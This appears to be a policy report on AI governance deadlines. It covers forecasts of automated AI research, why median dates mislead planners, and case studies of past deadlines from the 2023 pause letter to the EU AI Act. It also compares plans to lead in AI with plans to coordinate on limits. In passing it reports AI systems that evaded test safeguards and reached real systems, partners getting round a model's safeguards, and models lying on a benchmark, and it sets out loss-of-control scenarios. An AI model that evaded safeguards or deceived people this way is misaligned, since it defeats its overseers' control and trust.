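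Some plans, including IFP's verification programme, give no date. ControlAI wants its first phase immediately, which requires no forecast but doesn't help a legislator work out the consequences of a year's delay.

### Forecasts of different events

A planner who wants an arrival date has many to choose from, but they concern different events. The AI Futures Project uses the term Automated Coder for AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add two later milestones:

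- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question on "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that passes a fixed set of tests. A harder question, on the first general AI system, also requires robotic skill, including assembling a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Its definition of artificial general intelligence requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

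The table applies the deadline rule to some of these forecasts. The Metaculus dates come from its July 2026 question list, and the 2050 date comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). METR's 2032 date comes from a simple model that IFP cites.

| Event | Forecast date | Latest start for a three-year measure with a one-year margin |
|---|---|---|
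| Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2023 |
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | March 2024 |
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | August 2024 |
| AI can do over 99% of AI R&D tasks | 2032 | 2028 |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | October 2028 |
| AI outperforms professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 | 2046 |

The experts give an 80 per cent chance that such AI arrives before 2100, and the 2050 date is their median if it does. Together, these figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

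Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is real disagreement, and part comes from differing definitions. A treaty on AI research has to work before AI can take over that research, even if robots and AI legal assistants are still poor. More generous unemployment insurance can wait until AI replaces office workers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi also distinguishes a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Planners need that date most, but it could pass before anyone recognises it.

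The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If an early measure does slow it, there is more time for later measures. Under the cap on research compute that Kokotajlo suggests, 24 months of progress might take 32 to 48 months.

### How the dates moved

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, sets the intelligence explosion in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the single most likely year.

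Later that year, the evidence seemed to favour longer timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's probability of full AI R&D automation before 2028, because progress had not been unusually fast. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But one forecaster who commented on the same update had moved their forecast slightly later, mostly after thinking harder about existing views.

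The group's August method shows why such dates move so easily. Let *U* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today. The method assumes that *U* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, every *D* months, until coding is about 20 times as fast as it would be without AI:

months until the Automated Coder = *D* × log₂(19 / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates, a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, give a wait of about 21 months, until spring 2028. A speed-up of 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, lengthens the wait to 44 months. The speed-up of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April, combined with a doubling time of 3.5 months, shortens it to nine months. The AI Futures Project also extrapolated from company revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging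 sign that its forecasts were robust.

Within three months, new evidence had overturned those forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. In August, they had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4 per cent, even under their most aggressive model.

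All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 between 35 and 65 per cent. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030. The agreement between the three August methods was therefore weak evidence for their date, since all three could miss the same acceleration.

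The November estimates deserve similar caution. They range from February 2027 to mid-2028 depending on the method, but most rely heavily on data from one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Indian Express notes that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while benchmark progress had not quite doubled. A forecast based on how productive people feel could easily give too early a date.

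Other observers changed their forecasts less. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*.

Forecasters' track records offer some help in choosing between these dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. The same adjustment, counted from November 2026, turns OpenAI's March 2028 target into a range from March 2028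 to late 2030. A pattern in short-range predictions may not hold that far ahead, but it is a reason to doubt that 2050 is a safe date to plan around.

### Why the medians mislead

Suppose a government wants a monitor to work before AI can automate AI research. In this invented example, the lead time is two years (a 30 per cent chance), three years (50 per cent) or five years (20 per cent), and it doesn't depend on when the capability arrives. The table gives the chance that the monitor is ready for each possible arrival date:

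| Capability arrives | Chance of this date | Ready if work starts January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 25% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Mid-2029 | 20% | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Mid-2031 | 25% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Mid-2035 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Overall** | | **78.5%** | **56%** | **50%** |

The median arrival date is mid-2031 and the median lead time is three years. Work that starts in January 2027 should therefore finish in January 2030, with 18 months to spare. Yet the monitor is ready in time in only 56 per cent of cases:

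(0.25 × 0) + (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.25 × 0.80) + (0.30 × 1) = 0.56

The 18-month margin disappears because the capability's arrival date and the project's length both vary, and finishing years early in one case does not make up for finishing late in another. If the capability arrives in mid-2028, even the fastest project finishes six months too late.

Without a margin, the medians give a latest start of mid-2028. To be 90 per cent sure of being ready, a government would have had to start by mid-2025, a margin of three years. The margin depends mostly on the early end of the forecast, which a roadmap leaves out when it quotes only a median.

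In practice, the lead time and the arrival date may not be independent. Faster AI progress could help engineers build the monitor sooner, and an alarmed government might pay for more engineers. But even if the shortest lead times always went with the earliest arrivals, a January 2027 start would succeed only 60 per cent of the time, because every lead time in the example is at least two years.

### Should the deadline move with the forecast?

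If every arrival date in the example moved a year earlier, the chance of success for a January 2027 start would fall to 50 per cent, the same as if the work had started a year late. Cutting a year from every lead time would raise that chance to 78.5 per cent, so a government that has missed its best starting date can recover some of the loss by building something simpler.

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in mid-2027, the rule gives a start date that has already passed. Even if verification tools took only two years to build, engineers would have had to start in mid-2025, with no margin. The government then has to use a cruder measure, delay the capability or accept being late. Lifland and colleagues favour delay, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

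A deadline that changed with every forecast revision would be hard to work to. Lifland's median moved about three years in one update, and an agency can't hire engineers, dismiss them and rehire them each quarter. For preparation that takes few resources, a sensible policy is to bring work forward when forecasts move earlier and keep the existing schedule when they move later, treating the extra time as margin. That policy would be hard to defend for a restriction that imposes a heavy burden, because forecasts fluctuate and the most alarming one would always end up setting the restriction's date.

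thezvi argues that a plan is no good if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027, or if it fails when events take longer. The second half of that advice is easy to neglect after a frightening report. A campaign that spends all its money and goodwill on 2027 may have nothing left for 2029.

In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published on the news site Defense One in November 2026, Croxton (2026) wrote that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. If it doesn't, politicians may discount the next warning, because few of them will remember what probability the forecasters gave. That would be partly unfair, since events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance fail to happen half the time.

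The wording of a deadline can limit this damage. The requirement "A monitor must pass hostile testing by 2029" stays reasonable even if superintelligence takes until 2033, whereas the forecast "Superintelligence is coming in 2027" would then have been false since 1 January 2028. Intermediate predictions also help. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if Anthropic had also said what should happen before powerful AI arrives. Outsiders could then have judged much earlier whether the forecast was on course.

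### The cost of being early

People who want early action often argue that being late is much worse than being early. Whether that justifies an earlier start depends on the cost. Let *C* be the extra cost of starting a year earlier, *p* the resulting increase in the chance of being ready, and *L* the expected harm that a timely measure would prevent. The earlier start is worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

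In the example, starting in January 2027 instead of January 2028 raises the chance of success by six percentage points. To justify the earlier start, the harm prevented must be at least 17 times the extra cost. For $50 million of research, that is about $830 million, far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. For a restriction that costs the economy $100 billion, the threshold is about $1.7 trillion, and whether to start early depends on disputed estimates of catastrophe.

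This is why the argument supports research and preparation better than it supports a halt. IFP limits its near-term recommendations to measures that have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely. Better cybersecurity clearly qualifies because it also protects systems from ordinary criminals.

Starting early can waste work as well as money, because engineers may design a monitor for chips that data centres have replaced by the time it works. A government that waits a year will know more, but maybe not as much more as it hopes. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty about the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that it probably would, but that the uncertainty could also grow. The uncertainty is most likely to grow if AI turns out to be further away, because the possible dates then spread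 over more years. A government that waits, hoping to learn that it has plenty of time, could therefore end up less certain about how much time it has.

### Can a plan avoid forecasts?

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI, because no validated method produces them. It also argues that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This criticism is about the probability of extinction, not the date at which a capability arrives. The paper describes quantitative forecasts as generally good, and one of its authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

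Their demand for an explanation still applies to deadlines. A minister who restricted AI training because of a forecast for 2027 would have to explain the forecast to the public, but much of the strongest evidence is in METR's redacted passages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That may justify the secrecy, but the minister would still be asking voters to accept restrictions based on evidence they can't see.

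The usual reply is that every deadline implies a forecast. A government that starts a three-year project in January 2030 is assuming that the danger won't arrive before 2033, or that being late won't matter much. Having no deadline also involves an assumption about timing, which is harder to criticise because nobody has written it down. Triggers don't remove the need for a forecast, because a measure that takes three years to build has to be triggered at least three years before the danger arrives.

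This reply shows that planners can't avoid forecasting, but it gives them no reason to trust any particular forecast. A planner who distrusts all the published dates can still use the lead times to decide what to start now. Cheap measures that take years to build should come first, because it is hard to make up lost time later by spending more.

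## What happened when governance deadlines came due?

Campaigners, companies and governments have set public deadlines for AI since 2023, and several have now passed. A handful of well-known cases can illustrate why some deadlines are met and others are not, but the sample is too small and selective to show how often each happens.

### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies did not agree to it quickly.

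No general pause followed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had made no commitment.

In March 2023, a pause lacked the consent of every leading developer, a way to confirm that they had stopped, and a government prepared to step in, all of which it needed. It was also hard to check whether a model in training would be more powerful than GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took and nobody can measure how powerful a model is until much of its training is done. A limit in FLOP, like those in the MIRI draft, would have solved part of this problem.

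### The Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could meet them without the others. Four more companies joined later. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

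To publish a framework, a company needed little more than staff to write it and managers to approve it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only one more by September 2024, from the start-up Magic. By March 2025, METR counted 12. The deadline probably explains much of that increase, since eight companies published frameworks within about six months.

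The number of companies that kept the promise depends on the standard used. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each signatory published. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also graded the original 16 signatories on the content of what they published.

| Test | When | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework, drafts included | Early 2025 | 11 of 20, including 10 of the original 16 |
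| Fulfilled every part of the promise, in the Midas Project's judgement | February 2025 | 6 of the original 16 |
| Published a framework | December 2025 | 12 of 20 |

The Midas Project found that four of the other ten companies it graded had partly complied and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus.

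Progress nearly stopped after the summit. Nvidia published a framework by March 2025, but six companies, including France's Mistral, had still published nothing as of METR's December 2025 list. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

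In March 2025, only seven of the 12 published frameworks contained the conditions for halting development that the companies had promised. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's first draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months late. It barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

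xAI's limit was at least specific enough for outsiders to notice the discrepancy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found many commitments so vague that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them.

Companies had weak reasons to do more. Publicity could embarrass a company that published nothing, but a company with a strict framework might have to slow down while its competitors continued. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

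Earlier promises that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 had similarly uneven results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, an average score of 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. But its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and more critics watching them.

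### When publishing became a legal duty

California turned a similar promise into law with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

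xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, one day before the deadline. The timing suggests the law prompted it, though xAI may have had other reasons. Anthropic also published a new document shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy because it defined levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

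The legal deadline therefore seems to have worked better than the summit at getting companies to publish documents on time, but it may also have made those documents more cautious. A company that must obey its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. The penalty, at most $1 million per violation, adds only modest pressure to promise more.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced red lines, covering what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them for. Governments had 15 months to choose the lines, decide how to tell when a system had crossed one, and give somebody the power to enforce them.

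By late November 2026, they had reached no such agreement. The nearest thing was a statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders endorsed it, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. Its supporters asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiations.

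A second text followed on 9 November, when French President Macron gathered governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies committed to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency gave no timetable or system of sanctions.

On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they meet that deadline, the framework could arrive about 11 months after the date in the Red Lines call.

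*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) suggests that progress may have to wait for a crisis, and the events of 2026 partly support this view. The leaders who signed in September cited recent cases of AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and gained access to real systems. So far the alarm has led only to statements. The two governments with the most advanced AI have not signed them, and a campaign that publicizes a deadline may have no way to make either government meet it.

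### Europe's high-risk rules

Unlike the Red Lines call, the European Union's AI Act had a binding text, regulators and fines, yet its most important deadline also slipped. The Act came into force in August 2024. It requires the makers of "high-risk" AI to manage risks, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. High-risk AI includes software that screens job applicants, grades exams or forms a safety part of a medical device.

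The Act describes these duties in general terms, for example by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The detail was to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Companies do not have to use these standards, but if a company follows one that the Commission has accepted, the law presumes that it has met the matching duty, so it does not have to build its own argument for each point.

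The backward chain looked like this:

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025 | They missed the date and later aimed for the end of 2026 |
| Each member state names its enforcement authorities | August 2025 | Many were late |
| Duties begin for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Legislators moved them to 2 December 2027 |
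| Duties begin for AI in products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2027 | Legislators moved them to 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's request in May 2023 gave the standards bodies only 23 months, and legislators did not finish the Act until mid-2024. That left about ten months to write standards for the final text. Companies, public bodies and consumer groups also had to agree on how to manage risks to fundamental rights, a subject on which engineers had little earlier work to draw on.

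Under the original plan, companies would have had 15 months between the standards and the first duties. Once the standards were delayed to the end of 2026, the duties would have started about five months before them. The new start date for the duties leaves a gap of about 11 months after the standards, which any further delay to the standards will shorten.

Relying on all 27 member states to name their authorities on time created a separate risk. If each had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would was only about 25 per cent.

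### The case for delay and the case against

In July 2025, the Commission ruled out any pause in applying the Act, after dozens of European companies asked for one. That November, it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It argued that the standards, the official guidance and many national authorities were not ready. Companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, pay for the work, and perhaps redo it when the standards arrived.

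The Commission first proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the member states removed this condition and made the two latest dates the fixed start dates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start.

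Critics object that delay rewards companies that weren't ready. Companies that spent money to comply by August 2026 gained nothing over competitors that had waited. Some businesses that help write the standards would also benefit from a later deadline, so postponing the duties whenever the standards are late gives them less reason to hurry. Companies may also reasonably expect the next deadline to move.

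The 16-month delay to the first date also has a lasting effect on the people the Act is meant to protect, because the duties mostly do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin. More hiring and credit-scoring systems can now be released before that date and stay exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

The Commission was right that enforcing duties nobody had explained would have been unfair, particularly to small companies with few lawyers. But there were alternatives to postponing everything. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies do not deliver, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply, as they would be under the standards. Legislators could also have started the duties on time and postponed only the fines.

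*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 29 European AI experts, conducted in mid-2024, before most of this happened. The experts broadly agreed that whether the rules stayed relevant would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their technical details or scope. The panel was small and included few people from industry, but the delay fits the experts' warning, since nobody had shown that the high-risk duties were wrong.

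### The rules for general-purpose models

Other duties in the same Act began on schedule, on 2 August 2025. Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The makers of the most powerful models also had to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice explaining how to comply was due by 2 May but came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. The Commission still kept the legal start date.

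This process depended on fewer steps. The Commission's AI Office ran the drafting with a group of independent experts, and the Commission enforces these rules itself, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments. Only a few companies make the most powerful models, and several of them already had safety frameworks to build on. The code, as quoted by METR, asks for some of the same things as those frameworks, including measurable levels of risk, with at least one that the model has not yet reached.

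The deadline was also easier to keep because it required less at first. The Commission could not fine providers until August 2026, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Legislators could have phased in the rules for high-risk systems the same way.

### What the successful deadlines had in common

| Deadline | Who had to act | Binding? | What it depended on | Could outsiders check it? | Result |
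|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | All AI laboratories | No | Agreement among rivals, and monitoring | Hardly | Missed |
| Seoul frameworks | Each company that signed | No | The company's own work | Publication, yes; quality, partly | 11 of 20 published |
| California frameworks | Each large developer | Yes | The company's own work | Publication, yes; quality, partly | xAI and Anthropic published in time |
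| Red lines | Governments in general | No | A treaty or similar agreement | Yes | No agreement by late November 2026 |
| EU high-risk duties | Makers of high-risk AI | Yes | Standards and national authorities | Partly | Postponed |
| EU general-purpose duties | Providers of the models | Yes | A late but optional code | Partly | Legal date held |

The deadlines that were met named who had to act, bound them by law and depended on few other people. The Seoul promise had no legal force and achieved about half of what its signatories had hoped. A legal duty was not enough for Europe's high-risk rules, where the people who had to comply were waiting for standards that others controlled. The number of dependencies seems to explain that case best, although six examples are too few to separate it from other causes, such as industry pressure. The many separate actions in America's AI Action Plan would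 provide a larger sample.

A result that anyone can check, such as a published framework, is easier to demand and deliver but can be less valuable. Anyone could see on 10 February 2025 whether a company had published a framework, but not whether its models were safer. OpenAI's target for an AI research intern concerned a more important result, although it left the company to judge its own success.

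Europe also had a useful early warning, but no decision was tied to it. CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for standards, 15 months before the first duties were due to apply. If the Act had required the Commission to start writing common specifications as soon as the deadline was missed, companies might have had something to work from by August 2026.

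## Do plans to lead and plans to coordinate conflict in the first years?

The governments with the largest AI industries mostly plan to lead in AI rather than limit it. Some of their first steps, such as tracking advanced chips, would also help inspectors check compliance with a treaty to limit AI, but others, such as building data centres as fast as possible, could make such a treaty harder to police. A government that has not yet chosen between leading and coordinating could safely begin with the steps that serve both goals.

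### Working back from American dominance

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its premise is that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Read from that end state, the chain runs roughly like this:

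1. Other countries must build on American technology, so the government helps companies to export chips, models and software as complete packages. Allies who cannot get them may turn to America's rivals.
2. America must have the most powerful systems, and export controls must keep rivals from getting the hardware to match them.
3. Companies need data centres and chip factories to build those systems.
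4. The data centres need electricity, and American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid has grown rapidly.
5. Agencies must therefore speed up permits and remove rules that slow construction.

The plan groups its actions under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Agencies could start most of them at once, but the plan sets a clear order for the electricity grid, in which the country first keeps existing power stations running, then gets more out of existing lines, and then adds new sources.

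The White House's AI Action Plan sets hardly any deadlines. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, expected agencies to carry out its policies within six to twelve months. But IFP cites a government review which found that a new transmission line takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, so a line begun in July 2025 would open around 2035. Unless developers find power elsewhere, the grid is probably on the plan's critical path.

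The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan as of 27 August 2026, 13 months after publication. The research institute divided the plan into 103 recommendations and gave credit only for progress that the public could verify:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
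| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Completed" means the administration had produced a public administrative output, which is an easy standard to meet. The export programme had received 78 applications, but the government had not named any priority packages. The Department of Energy had chosen four federal sites for a first round of data centres, but the audit found no completed data centres. Some of this work began before the plan, since the department had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025.

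Progress was greatest where one department could act alone, and weakest where progress depended on construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. The earlier deadlines show the same pattern. The audit's method explains part of it, though, because a department can issue guidance alone but needs others to build a power station.

### China's dated targets

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set targets for adopting AI in its "AI+" policy of August 2025. By 2027, China is to integrate AI broadly into six fields, including science, industry and public governance, and smart devices and AI agents are to pass 70 per cent penetration. The penetration target rises to 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy". That year was already the deadline for the national goal of basically achieving socialist modernisation,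 so the date reflects politics more than a forecast of AI capability.

To reach these targets, the policy calls for better Chinese AI chips, larger computing clusters, more data, open-source models and trained staff. Ministries then write plans for their own sectors. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, for example, call for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

The State Council argues for this order on the grounds that China already has abundant data, a complete industrial system and many places to apply AI. It expects demand for new applications to produce scientific breakthroughs. The White House puts more weight on having the most powerful models, but it also says slow adoption in large organisations is holding back AI's benefits.

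China's targets are harder to check than they look because the policy does not specify whether 70 per cent refers to people, companies or devices, or what counts as an agent. Officials could therefore choose whichever measure shows success.

China also has a plan for other countries, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published days after the American one. It has 13 points and no deadlines of its own, and it proposes risk testing, preparation for AI emergencies, and the United Nations as the main channel for governance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the conference where the plan was released, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025). A follow-up in July 2026 covers eight areas, including access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China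 to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The cooperation on offer is mostly about access to AI. A diplomat who wanted a limit on AI capability could build on the points about testing and emergencies, but none of the 13 points commits China to slowing down. China does ask countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which presumably include American export controls. The White House wants to counter Chinese influence in the UN and other international bodies.

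### Four scenarios and a theory of deterrence

MIRI's governance researchers set out four possible responses to advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and rated the danger of each:

| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
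| US National Project | Washington races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies lead, with little interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals hold each other back by threatening to damage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they favour the first scenario. That scenario's low rating for war is the most questionable, because it depends on the major powers agreeing. Enforcing a halt against a nuclear power that refused could be very dangerous.

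The Action Plan mostly resembles Light-Touch, with export controls added. MIRI's researchers expect Light-Touch to end once AI matters enough to national security. That prediction fits an event in June 2026, when, according to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards.

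A National Project would need much more. The US government would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid war, keep control of the AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and stop anyone from using the project to seize power at home. MIRI's researchers think the project would be unacceptably dangerous because some of these conditions look so hard to meet.

The Threat of Sabotage resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The argument starts from the possibility that advanced AI could give one country a decisive military advantage. A rival that saw this coming might prefer to sabotage the project rather than lose. If each country expects the other to do so, both may hold back without a treaty. This works only if:

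time to notice the project + time to sabotage it < time the project needs to gain a decisive advantage

If spies need three months to recognise a dangerous project and saboteurs need another two, they could stop a project that needs a year, but not one that automated AI R&D has shortened to four months. Security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. MIRI's researchers point out that governments might have to cooperate closely to get that much visibility, and the result could resemble an Off Switch. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres follows the same logic, but inspectors provide the visibility.

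### Which first steps are shared?

Despite their low opinion of a National Project, MIRI's researchers think much of the preparation for one would also help a halt. Six common proposals compare as follows:

| Step | What it does for a lead | What it does for coordination | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Exposes smuggling | Gives inspectors a count to start from | Hardly |
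| Model-weight security | Stops rivals from copying the best models | Stops thieves from adding new competitors | Hardly, except with deterrence by sabotage |
| A stronger government testing body | Warns of abilities that rivals will soon have | Can inform a decision to pause or to raise a ceiling | Hardly, if other governments trust it |
| Research transparency | Informs policy, but also informs rivals | Helps governments see dangerous work | Not for risk reports; yes for new algorithms |
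| Data-centre construction | Provides more compute | Adds hardware to monitor or shut down | Yes for a halt; less for a shared ceiling |
| Export controls | Keep rivals short of chips | Leave fewer chips to find, but may cost a rival's consent | Depends on timing and terms |

Chip tracking has support from people with different aims. The White House recommended exploring location verification to keep chips out of "countries of concern". TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reports that two sponsors of the Chip Security Act, one from each party, welcomed this, though nobody had settled the cost or the technical details. In August 2026, IFP was still urging Congress to pass the bill, and IFP also wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, to compile a chip registry from chipmakers' sales records.

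A treaty would need more than an American registry, which would not cover chips that Chinese companies make. Chinese inspectors would also need a reason to trust the American records. A matching Chinese registry could be a sensible early request in talks, because each government could start its own without the other's permission.

IFP thinks well-resourced states can already steal the weights of leading American models, and it wants the government to build a prototype data centre that could resist their attacks. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million. IFP also warns that monitoring devices can give attackers new ways in, a conflict the table doesn't show, so it keeps this high-security cluster separate from its proposed pilot for full verification. An AI treaty would eventually need sites that are both secure and open to inspection,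 and engineers have more freedom to combine these features before companies build thousands of sites.

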